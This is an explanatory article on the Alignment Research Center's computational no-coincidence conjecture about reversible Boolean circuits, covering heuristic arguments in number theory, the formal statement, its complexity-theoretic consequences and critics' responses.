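# The computational no-coincidence conjecture and the search for heuristic explanations

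## Background: mathematical coincidences, heuristic arguments and ARC's aim

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. It concerns circuits, which are fixed sequences of simple operations on bits, and a property so demanding that a random circuit should essentially never have it. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a short hint that lets a fast algorithm distinguish it from nearly all random circuits. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded to work on the safety of advanced AI, formulated the conjecture in 2023 as part of an effort to explain the behaviour of neural networks. Eric Neyman published it on 14 February 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

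### Gowers's principle

The informal idea behind the conjecture comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Mathematicians hold firm opinions about unproved statements, and Timothy Gowers (2023) asked where their confidence comes from in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, an essay in the first issue of the Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy. In one of his examples, most mathematicians believe that π is normal, meaning that in the long run each digit makes up a tenth of its decimal expansion, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Yet nobody can even rule out that every digit of π is a 0 or a 1 from some point on. When Gowers wrote, computers had produced 62.8 trillion digits without any sign of a pattern, but no finite number of digits can prove or disprove that π is normal.

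Gowers argues that a bias in the digits of π would need a reason, and that almost every reason he can imagine would produce a bias visible within the first million digits. This argument rests on his no-coincidence principle, that whenever "an apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, something accounts for it. In Neyman's example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, one would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if the explanation fell short of a proof.

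The word "outrageous" matters because a mildly unlikely event needs no reason. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, though only about 7% of the numbers in that range are. A much less likely coincidence is that e^(π√163) equals 262537412640768743.99999999999925... An arbitrary number of this kind has roughly a one in a trillion chance of lying so close to an integer. The reason this one does is that number theory gives a series for e^(π√163) whose first two terms are the integers 640320³ and 744 and whose other terms are tiny.

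Gowers restricts the principle to natural statements, and it fails without some such restriction. For example, the twenty digits of π starting at the thousandth place had, on the face of it, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being what they are, but nobody thinks this needs an explanation. He also does not require the reason to be rigorous. On his reading, mathematicians who call a statement "probably true" are judging how likely it is that a good argument, not necessarily a proof, exists for or against it.

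### Chebyshev's bias

A pattern in the primes shows how having a reason for a claim can differ from having a proof of it. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 on division by 4, and in the long run the two classes have equal shares. But Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that the remainder-3 primes seem to stay ahead. *Prime Number Races*, by Granville and Martin, lists 4,808 of them up to 100,000, against 4,783 with remainder 1. The remainder-1 primes first lead at 26,861, lose the lead almost immediately, and do not regain it until 616,841.

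The reason lies in the squares of primes. Bernhard Riemann showed that the quantity with a simple smooth approximation is the number of primes up to x plus half the number of squares of primes up to x, plus some smaller terms. The square of an odd prime always leaves remainder 1. If the combined count splits evenly between the two classes, the remainder-1 class must therefore contain fewer primes, by about √x/ln x. At x = 100,000 this estimate is 27, and the actual gap is 25. At 50,000 the estimate is 21 but the gap is 34, because the exact formula also contains oscillating terms of comparable size.

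Proving this was much harder. In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed that the remainder-3 primes lead for 99.59% of all x, with each x weighted by 1/x, but their proof relies on two unproved assumptions. One is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which fixes the line on which the zeros of certain functions lie; these zeros control how the primes spread over remainder classes. The other is linear independence, meaning that no exact rational relation holds among the heights of those zeros. In 2025 Neyman cited the bias as a coincidence that mathematicians understand but can prove only conditionally.

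His remark now needs an update. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for the functions in question. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer-readable proof passed every machine check. Linear independence is still open, and Mehdi-Nezhad and Rahimi (2026) still treat it as a hypothesis in *The centre of mass of the primes*, so the figure of 99.59% remains conditional. In *Chebyshev's bias without linear independence*, Hayani (2025) gave each prime p the weight 1/√p and showed, assuming only the generalized Riemann hypothesis, that the remainder-3 primes lead for essentially all x in this weighted count. That result should now hold unconditionally, and the explanation of the bias by squares is unchanged.

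### The presumption of independence

Arguments of this kind, which make a claim or an estimate plausible without proving it, are called heuristic arguments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) aimed to give them precise rules like those for proofs. They focused on one ingredient of such arguments, the presumption of independence. If we can estimate the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply the two estimates to estimate the probability of both. This is a default that can be overturned by pointing out a connection between A and B.

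Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, make a good test. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. If we treat "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" as independent, the probability that both are prime is about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over all x below a million gives a prediction of about 6,247 pairs. The true count is 8,169, nearly a third more.

The surplus arises because if x is an odd prime, x+2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a number drawn at random. Other small primes lower the estimate. For example, two independent numbers both avoid divisibility by 3 with probability 4/9, but x and x+2 both avoid it only when x leaves remainder 2, which has probability 1/3. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (Maynard, 2019) derives one such correction factor for each prime, and multiplying them in one at a time changes the estimate as follows.

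| Prime | Chance that it divides neither number, if independent | Actual chance | Factor | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| All primes together | | | 1.3203 | 8,248 |

The final estimate is off by 79, or about 1%. The fit improves for larger ranges, and in the table in *An Amazing Prime Heuristic* (Caldwell, 2021), the predicted and actual counts below 10¹⁵ differ by less than one part in a million.

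The correction for 2 is valid, but on its own it makes the estimate worse, changing a shortfall of about 1,900 into an excess of about 4,300. Christiano and colleagues expect this of any method of this kind. A sound argument can move an estimate away from the truth, and someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some. They also distinguish two ways an estimate can fail. Chance may produce a few more or fewer pairs than expected, or, more seriously, someone may notice a connection that overturns the estimate. For example, the same independence assumption predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x+1, but one of any two consecutive integers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. No one has found such an obstacle for twin primes, though it remains unproved that there are infinitely many of them.

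Even careful mathematicians can make reasonable-sounding conjectures that are false. Caldwell recounts that G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured that every pattern of spacings among primes recurs infinitely often unless divisibility rules it out. They also conjectured that, far enough out, no stretch of k consecutive whole numbers contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to k do. In 1972 Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two conjectures cannot both be true, and most mathematicians now expect the second to be false.

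A proof verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict. To formalize heuristic arguments, Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, which takes a statement and any number of arguments and always returns a best guess. It must accept several arguments at once because no single one is final. They list properties that a reasonable estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant arguments should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all the properties on their list. To gauge roughly how far informal heuristics reach, they sampled Wikipedia's pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the number too seriously, because they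 had no formal standard to guard against their own bias.

### Why ARC wants explanations of neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. A network with random values has a high loss, so Neyman, writing for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats a trained network's low loss as a surprising mathematical fact about one particular computation. Training explains how the network came to exist, but ARC wants to know which features of the finished calculation make its loss low. Neyman believes an answer always exists, based on Gowers's principle that surprising mathematical structure has an explanation.

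ARC has two uses in mind for heuristic explanations of neural networks. In mechanistic anomaly detection, an algorithm would use an explanation of a network's normal behaviour to flag inputs on which the network reaches its output differently. In tail risk estimation, an algorithm would use the network's structure to estimate how likely a serious failure is, even when it is too rare to turn up in testing.

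Neither use requires a person to understand the explanation. This separates ARC's aim from most of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks in terms people can follow. Both study a network's internals closely, and Neyman expects some methods to overlap. But ARC does not think it safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. ARC also wants to explain all of a network's performance, while an interpretability researcher may be content to explain part of it. ARC therefore can't rely on convenient assumptions about how the network stores information, such as that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of its internal values.

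This aim is ambitious, and Neyman reports that some researchers share the intuition behind it while others do not. The two sides would have trouble debating an informal principle, which is partly why he wrote down a precise conjecture. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in this sense and change direction.

### Circuits, short proofs and verifiers

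ARC states its conjecture for Boolean circuits, which are simpler than neural networks. A Boolean circuit takes a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and passes them through a fixed arrangement of gates. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1.

To apply the presumption of independence here, we assume that each input bit is 1 half the time, treat the inputs to every gate as independent, and work through to the output. In a three-input example from Christiano and colleagues, this method gives a 30/64 (47%) chance that the circuit outputs 1, while the true figure is 25%. The estimate is too high because the two AND gates that feed the final XOR gate share an input, so they tend to agree. An estimator that accounted for this would do better.

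For large circuits, the alternative of running random inputs can be hopeless, because telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples. A heuristic argument still works at that scale. For example, the cryptographic function SHA-256 scrambles its input into 256 bits. If its outputs behave like independent coin flips, the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs produces all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶), or about 63%.

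The conjecture uses circuits made of reversible gates, whose output always determines their input. An AND gate is not reversible, because three different input pairs give an output of 0. One reversible gate is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves two of them unchanged, and flips the third exactly when the other two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. A circuit built only from reversible gates never sends two different inputs to the same output, so it permutes the possible strings of bits.

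An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size 100, the cube is a million steps, while 2¹⁰⁰ is a 31-digit number of steps, too many to run. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The question "Does any input make this circuit output 1?" is in NP because such an input is itself the proof. The class coNP consists of the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. The question "Does this circuit output 1 on every input?" is in coNP because one failing input proves that the answer is "no". A short proof that the circuit outputs 1 on every input would have to cover all the inputs at once. Such proofs would always exist if NP and coNP were equal, but most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ.

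A verifier is an algorithm that checks a proof. In ARC's setting, it takes a circuit and an advice string π, and accepts or rejects in polynomial time. (Complexity theorists usually use "advice" for a string that depends only on the size of the input, but ARC's advice may be different for every circuit.) A verifier for an NP question must never accept when the answer is "no", whatever string it receives. ARC's verifier may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks the property, provided that advice can make it accept only a small share of random circuits. This makes its advice more like a heuristic argument than a proof.

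## The conjecture, clause by clause

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Such a circuit C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
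- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π makes V accept.

V could meet one condition by accepting everything and the other by rejecting everything. The conjecture is that a single algorithm can meet both. The advice can be arbitrarily hard to find, as long as V can check it quickly. Neyman expects that it need not be much longer than a description of the circuit. He also concedes that the formal statement is weaker than the idea behind it, because a verifier could meet both conditions using advice that can't naturally be read as a description of the circuit's structure.

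### Drawing a circuit at random

The 99% is well defined only once we specify how to draw a random circuit. Neyman suggests circuits of n² layers with n gates in each layer. In each layer, the 3n wires are randomly assigned to gates, three per gate, and each gate applies a random one of the 8! = 40,320 bijections on three bits. For n = 10, this gives 100 layers of 10 gates, or 1,000 gates.

Neyman thinks the details probably matter little if the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well, but some choices of gate would make the conjecture trivial. Gay, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*, point out that gates on two wires generate only affine permutations, in which each output bit is an XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped. V could check whether an affine circuit has P by solving a system of linear equations, without any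 advice. Using only Toffoli gates would also make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate changes nothing when its inputs are all 0, so these circuits all map the all-zeros input to itself. None of them has P, and a verifier that rejected everything would meet both conditions.

### How unlikely P is

Suppose that a random reversible circuit behaves like a random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. He and O'Donnell (2024), in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, discuss a cryptographic conjecture under which no fast algorithm could tell some quite shallow random circuits from random permutations, so this is a reasonable model. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each of them has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros, which we can call a hit. If we treat the inputs as independent, the chance of no hits at all is

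(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 there are 1,048,576 such inputs, and each is a hit with probability 1/1,024. We therefore expect 1,024 hits, and the chance of getting none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

This can't be the true probability for random circuits, since some small circuits have P. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. At n = 20, a random circuit has at least about a 2⁻¹²²'⁰⁰⁰ chance of consisting of one layer of negations followed by 399 layers that do nothing. That is far larger than e^(−2²⁰), which is about 2⁻¹'⁵¹³'⁰⁰⁰. The model fails here because small circuits can produce only a tiny fraction of all permutations. By a counting argument that He and O'Donnell mention, almost every even permutation of n-bit strings needs roughly 2ⁿ gates. The model estimates the chance of having P by luck, without any structure to account for it.

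There are so many circuits that some could have P by luck even if the chance for each is small. Neyman's post doesn't compare the two in numbers, but we can do so by counting circuits. We can describe a gate by naming its three wires and saying which of the 40,320 bijections it is. At n = 20 this takes about 33 bits, so 264,000 bits are enough for all 8,000 gates, and there are at most 2²⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰ such circuits. If each has P by luck with probability 2⁻¹'⁵¹³'⁰⁰⁰, the expected number of lucky circuits is at most about 2⁻¹'²⁴⁹'⁰⁰⁰, so we should not expect even one. The table gives the same comparison for other values of n.

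| n | Gates | Bits that suffice to describe the circuit | Improbability of P, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 15 | 3,375 | 107,000 | 47,000 |
| 17 | 4,913 | 159,000 | 189,000 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 264,000 | 1,513,000 |
| 30 | 27,000 | 939,000 | 1,549,000,000 |

At n = 10 and n = 15 the comparison fails, and we should expect many circuits that have P for no reason. The same happens at any n if we allow enough gates. Such circuits should appear at around 2ⁿ gates, ignoring slowly growing factors. With those factors included, the threshold at n = 20 is about 46,000 gates.

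Circuits of that size can satisfy P by luck without threatening the conjecture, because V's time limit grows with the size of the circuit. Running a circuit of about 2ⁿ gates on all 2²ⁿ relevant inputs takes about 2³ⁿ steps, the cube of the circuit's size, so V has time to check P directly and ignore the advice. The conjecture is nontrivial for circuits much smaller than 2ⁿ gates, where checking every input is too slow and luck is not a credible explanation for P.

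P is one example of an outrageous coincidence. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) uses another, a random reversible circuit on N bits that turns out to leave every input unchanged. A random permutation leaves every input unchanged with probability 1/(2ᴺ)!, which is about 1 in 10³⁵ for five bits. ARC claims that when a heuristic estimate like this fails, a better argument exists that would explain the failure.

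### A circuit with half a reason

The circuit that negates every bit has P for an obvious reason, which the advice could state. A harder case for V is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. Only the 2n scrambled bits affect whether an input is a hit. With the last n of them set to zero, 2ⁿ cases remain, and each is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ. We expect one hit instead of 2ⁿ, and the chance of none is about 1/e, or 37%.

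The idle bits make having P an unremarkable coincidence rather than an extreme one, but they do not determine whether a particular circuit has it. V must accept every circuit with P, including the 37% of this family that have it partly by luck. As far as anyone can tell, the idle bits are the only feature of those circuits that helps explain P, and the other 63% have idle bits too. Neyman concludes that V will inevitably accept some circuits that lack P. The conjecture allows this because very few random circuits leave n bits idle.

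If a circuit instead leaves only n − 3 bits untouched, we expect eight hits, and the chance of none is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. V still has to accept the circuits in this family that have no hits, so it will presumably accept thousands of circuits without P for each one that has it.

### The versions that ARC rejected

ARC's researchers first tried the idea on graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. They took three groups of n points and joined each pair of points from different groups with probability about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, each possible edge is present with probability 1/100, and we expect about a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC considered it an outrageous coincidence for a graph to have at least on the order of n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for some fixed ε above zero. If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, then for large n this would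 be so unlikely that none of the 2^(3n²) possible graphs should have that many by chance.

The corresponding no-coincidence statement is true. ARC limited the verifier to time proportional to the length of its input, because with enough time it could count the triangles. Some verifier within this limit accepts every sufficiently large graph with that many triangles, given suitable advice, while the share of random graphs for which some advice makes it accept tends to zero.

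The reason comes from linear algebra. We can record the edges between two groups in an n × n table of 0s and 1s, then subtract the average density from every entry. In a random graph, multiplying a vector by this table lengthens it by a factor of at most about n^(1/4). The three tables, one for each pair of groups, can then contribute at most about n × n^(3/4) = n^1.75 triangles beyond those expected from the density alone. If a graph has many more, one of its tables must lengthen some vector by more than the n^(1/4) bound, and that vector can serve as the advice. V multiplies the vector by the table and checks that the result exceeds the bound.

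So one kind of structure explains every outrageous case. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents, which are sums over the permutations of a table and are very hard to compute exactly. ARC's researchers concluded that these settings were not rich enough to make the principle interesting.

They moved on to Boolean circuits, which can express a great deal of mathematics. Neyman gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A circuit can take numbers k, p, q, a and b and check that p + q = 2k and that a × b equals neither p nor q. Goldbach's conjecture is then the claim that for every k above 1 there are p and q for which the circuit outputs 1 for all a and b above 1.

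In ARC's first version for circuits, C took n bits and returned a single bit, and the surprising property was that C always output 1. V could have checked for this without advice by running C on a few inputs, say twenty, and accepting if every output was 1. A random function would pass that test only about once in a million times.

Random circuits built from ordinary gates such as AND also posed a problem. These gates lose information, and once two inputs to a circuit have led to the same intermediate values, no later gate can separate them. In a deep enough layered circuit nearly all inputs merge, so most random circuits of this kind output the same bit whatever the input, and it is unsurprising to find one that always outputs 1.

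ARC's next version used circuits that take 2n bits and return n, and the property was that the output is never all zeros. Sampling no longer works, because a typical function gives all zeros on only one input in 2ⁿ. At n = 100, V would have to try about 10³⁰ inputs to expect to find one. But deep random circuits still tend to collapse to a constant output, which is rarely all zeros, so they often have the property by chance.

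Reversible gates prevent the collapse because they never merge two inputs. They are also the reason for P's form. A reversible circuit permutes all the strings of its length, so some input must produce all zeros, and the earlier property could never hold. P therefore fixes the last n input bits at zero and applies only to the last n output bits. This leaves a function from 2n bits to n bits, as before, and P holds when that function never outputs all zeros. Neyman does not rule out that some clever sampling method makes this version trivial too, in which case ARC would want to revise it.

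### Why 99% and not 100%

If we strengthened the second condition so that V never accepted a circuit without P, the advice would be an ordinary proof that the circuit has P. Every circuit with P would have a short proof, so the problem of deciding whether a circuit has P would be in NP.

That would be a dramatic result, because this question is as hard as any in coNP. Neyman shows this by a reduction, a way of turning one problem into another, from Circuit-SAT. Circuit-SAT asks whether any input makes an ordinary Boolean circuit B, with n input bits, output 1. If there is such an input, B is satisfiable. From B we build a reversible circuit C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

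- if B(x) = 1, C′ leaves x, y and z unchanged;
- if B(x) = 0, C′ leaves x and y unchanged and flips every bit of z.

Applying C′ twice restores the input, so C′ is a permutation. If an input ends in n zeros, then z is all zeros. In that case, if B(x) = 1, the output also ends in n zeros, which violates P. If B(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. C′ therefore has P exactly when no x makes B output 1.

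Neyman's footnote mistakenly gives the condition as B being satisfiable, when it should be unsatisfiable. The conclusion still holds, because recognising unsatisfiable circuits is as hard as any problem in coNP.

We also have to build C′ from reversible gates on only 3n wires, with no blank wires to hold intermediate results. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, overcame a similar obstacle when proving that it is equally hard to tell whether two reversible circuits compute the same permutation. Jordan converts a logical formula into a sequence of controlled shuffles of five wires, which together rearrange the wires if the formula is true and cancel out if it is false. A related construction can borrow wires from the block y, whatever bits they hold, and restore them afterwards. It works for formulas, which are enough for the hardness result.

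So if every circuit that has P had a short proof of it, every "yes" instance of a coNP problem would have a short proof too, and coNP would lie inside NP. As Jordan notes, the two classes would then be equal, since swapping "yes" and "no" turns each into the other. Conversely, if NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, because a single hit refutes P and so the question of whether a circuit has P is in coNP.

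A perfect verifier would also satisfy the 99% version, as long as very few random circuits have P. A follow-up post of March 2025, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, observes that a disproof of the conjecture would therefore show that NP ≠ coNP. It would also settle the P versus NP problem. In that problem, P is the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer, not the property P. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes P versus NP in December 2026 as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

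The same follow-up post applies the 99% only to random circuits that lack P. This makes no real difference if the share of random circuits with P tends to zero, which ARC's researchers think is very likely. If that share did not tend to zero, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and they say they would have to abandon the conjecture.

The 1% lets V accept any circuit that looks unusual without working out whether it has P. For example, V could count the types of gate and accept every circuit with at least five idle gates, which are gates that do nothing. At n = 20, a random circuit of 8,000 gates contains 0.2 idle gates on average, and fewer than one in 100,000 contains five or more. This rule accepts the circuit that negates every bit, which has 7,980 idle gates when padded to full depth. V could not use the rule if it had to reject every circuit without P, since circuits with five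 idle gates usually lack P.

These simple tests will miss circuits with P whose gates look typical, and for those V depends on the advice. Even then, V only has to confirm a structure that is rare among random circuits and could lead to P. In the family with n idle bits, V can accept every circuit once the advice identifies those bits. A perfect verifier would need a short proof for each of the 37% of random circuits that have P, although they may differ from the rest only in happening to have no hits.

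The 99% figure is a convenient choice. Neyman suspects that the conjecture would still hold if V had to reject all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. The smaller the share, the more thoroughly V has to check that an apparent structure is the kind that could produce P.

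## Responses: doubts, a stronger form and a version for neural networks

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. Few experts have written about it, and no survey of their opinions exists. Neyman said in 2025 that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Asked by a reader what he based this on, he said he had done a doctorate in Columbia University's theory group and had discussed the conjecture with a few professors.

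The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson called himself skeptical in *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025. He suspects that an object with such an unlikely property might, by default, have it for some inscrutable reason. He still likes the question because it has an answer, which would tell us something about how far anyone can understand a neural network from its internals. Glauber De Bona, who wrote the follow-up post on amplifying the conjecture, also leans towards thinking it is false. ARC's researchers believe the conjecture, but add that if they have worded it badly, it is more likely to be trivially true than trivially false.

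### Truths with no short explanation

Readers of Neyman's post objected that many mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. One reader cited Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem, which shows that some theorems have only enormously long proofs in one formal system but short proofs in a stronger one. He also cited Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that the quickest way to learn what many simple programs do is to run them. If an arbitrary cellular automaton (a grid of cells that update by a fixed rule) takes 15,000 bits to describe and is still running after 15,000 steps, it may well run forever. The reader saw no cause to expect a neat reason for this. He thought that switching from proofs to heuristic arguments would not help, since any system of heuristic arguments would have gaps of its own.

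Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that the principle was never meant to cover such cases. Ten bits can single out any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur, and none of them needs an explanation. The principle applies only when an event is too improbable to be explained by the number of places it could have occurred. An automaton that keeps running does not meet this standard, because many automata keep running. ARC chose P to meet it.

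The same reader offered Skewes's number as a pattern that holds for a very long time and then breaks. The number of primes up to x is smaller than a standard smooth estimate, the logarithmic integral, for every x anyone has checked, yet it overtakes the estimate somewhere below about 10³¹⁷. But this example favours the principle, because the squares of primes that explain Chebyshev's bias also push the prime count below the estimate, and the oscillating terms only rarely outweigh them.

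Hilton's reply deals with truths that are merely arbitrary, but a circuit built to exploit Gödel's theorem is a harder test. Let B be a circuit that checks for counterexamples to a true statement whose shortest proof is astronomically long, and convert B into a reversible circuit C′ by the reduction from Circuit-SAT. C′ has P, but there may be no short proof that it does. However, C′ leaves two of its three blocks of bits unchanged, which almost no random circuit does, so V can accept every circuit of this form whether or not the statement is true. Gödel's theorem is therefore a much less serious obstacle for V than for a verifier that may never err.

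The reply does not establish that the reason for P is always short. If a circuit has P against odds of e^(−2ⁿ), its hits can't be independent. But this dependence could come from thousands of gates acting together in a way that no polynomial-length hint conveys. This is close to Aaronson's worry, and ARC has little to say against it for large circuits. Neyman says that ARC's belief about large circuits rests mostly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

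### Evidence from random circuits

A reader asked why a circuit drawn at random from all shallow circuits with P should have a short explanation. Neyman answered that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the structure responsible for P was obvious at a glance. He acknowledged that the question remains open for large circuits.

A short calculation makes the result unsurprising. A circuit has P if it carries one of the n final zeros of its input through unaffected by any other bit, flips it an odd number of times, and delivers it to one of the last n output places, because that output bit is then always 1. Of the 40,320 possible gates, 3 in 35 pass a given input bit, flipped or not, to one of their outputs. With n = 10 and 100 layers, a random circuit has this structure with probability about 2⁻³⁵⁴, while its chance of having P by chance alone is about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰. Nearly every circuit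 with P will have it for some simple reason like this one, so a random sample of them will look well explained. But the conjecture covers all circuits with P, including a minority far too small for sampling to find.

The proven results about random reversible circuits concern a few inputs at a time. Gay and colleagues show that these circuits are approximately k-wise independent. If we fix any k different inputs and draw a random circuit of suitable polynomial size, the k outputs are distributed as they would be under a random permutation, up to an exponentially small error.

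This already shows that P is rare. With k = 2 and circuits deep enough for the error to be well below 2⁻³ⁿ, the number of hits has an average of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its average, the share of circuits with no hits is at most about 2⁻ⁿ, or one in a million at n = 20. Neyman had guessed that the share was exponentially small but had not worked through a proof.

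The claim that no fast algorithm can tell random circuits from random permutations is still a conjecture. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP (here P is the complexity class), so nobody expects one soon. A proof also would not resolve the main difficulty, because it would describe typical circuits, while the no-coincidence conjecture depends on the rare circuits that have property P.

### Whether anyone could settle it

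The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, which would mean that it can't be proved from them. A proof that V accepts every circuit with P would have to rule out any circuit having P purely by chance. ARC finds it incredible that such a circuit exists, but expects that it is impossible to rule out. It still considers it realistic to find a particular V that very likely works, and regards finding one as a step towards formalizing heuristic arguments.

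One reader argued that nobody could prove a counterexample either. A counterexample would be an infinite family of circuits that all have P but need advice longer than any polynomial allows. Establishing it would require a proof that every circuit in the family has P. V could then use that single finite proof, with small changes, as the advice for each circuit, so the family would not be a counterexample. Neyman replied that this argument applies only to constructive proofs. Someone might instead show that every V misses some circuit without producing the circuit.

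A refutation of that kind would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, so it is unlikely to come soon. Refuting the conjecture under a standard cryptographic assumption would be easier, but nobody appears to have published such a result.

### A critic who partly changed his mind

Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial in 2024, had doubted the aim behind the conjecture. ARC wanted a single formal language for logical proofs and for statistical estimates based on presumed independence. Vaintrob thought these were separate subjects that happened to overlap in a few examples, such as the estimate for twin primes. He compared this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists without implying that a grand theory unites their fields.

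Vaintrob withdrew this criticism soon after Neyman's post appeared, following a conversation with Aaronson. He had come to think that a complete explanation of a circuit's surprising behaviour may need both kinds of reasoning. Suppose that a circuit always outputs 0. One part may do so because it tests cases of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote, and explaining that part requires a theorem. Another part may scramble its input into 100 bits and output 1 only if all of them are 0. The natural explanation for that part is statistical, since the chance of getting 100 zeros on any one input is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

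He kept several other objections. He expected any sufficiently ambitious version of the principle to be false or unprovable, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and because cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour behind a secret key. He also thought that ARC did not yet have results exciting enough to show that the field was productive, and he wanted it to study particular systems more and universal questions less.

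The point about secret keys matters more for ARC's practical aims than for the conjecture. The advice in the conjecture can contain the key, but a researcher who has to find the explanation isn't given the key.

### Pushing the 99% towards 100%

De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows how to turn a verifier V that meets the conjecture into a stricter one, given an extra assumption. A circuit is a false positive for V if it lacks P but some advice makes V accept it. At most 1% of the circuits without P are false positives for V.

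Whether C is a false positive is a question in NP, because a hit together with the misleading advice proves that C is one. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any question in NP. So some fast translation f turns C into another reversible circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive. The new verifier takes two pieces of advice and accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C).

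If C has P, it is not a false positive, so f(C) also has P and both pieces of advice exist. If C is a false positive, f(C) lacks P, and V may still reject f(C). De Bona assumes that a translation exists for which V does so for at least a fixed share δ of the false positives, and that the same δ holds in every round of the procedure. He calls this assumption Reduction-Regularity. After m rounds, at most 1% × (1 − δ)ᵐ of the circuits without P are false positives. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds bring this below one in a million.

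The drawback is a longer running time. If f takes |C|^γ steps on a circuit of size |C|, each round multiplies the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time by γ. Even with γ = 1.1, 88 rounds multiply the exponent by about 4,400. The verifier still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but it is too slow to use in practice.

The assumption may fail, because false positives have some structure that fools V, and De Bona concedes that f might carry that structure over into f(C). He suggests that translating C into a satisfiability problem and back would probably remove it. But the reduction from Circuit-SAT in Neyman's post produces circuits that leave 2n of their 3n bits unchanged, and V may well accept all of those, in which case δ would be zero. De Bona's argument needs a translation whose results look random to V, and he does not construct one. Hilton found the amplified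 conjecture plausible but saw no reason why Reduction-Regularity should hold.

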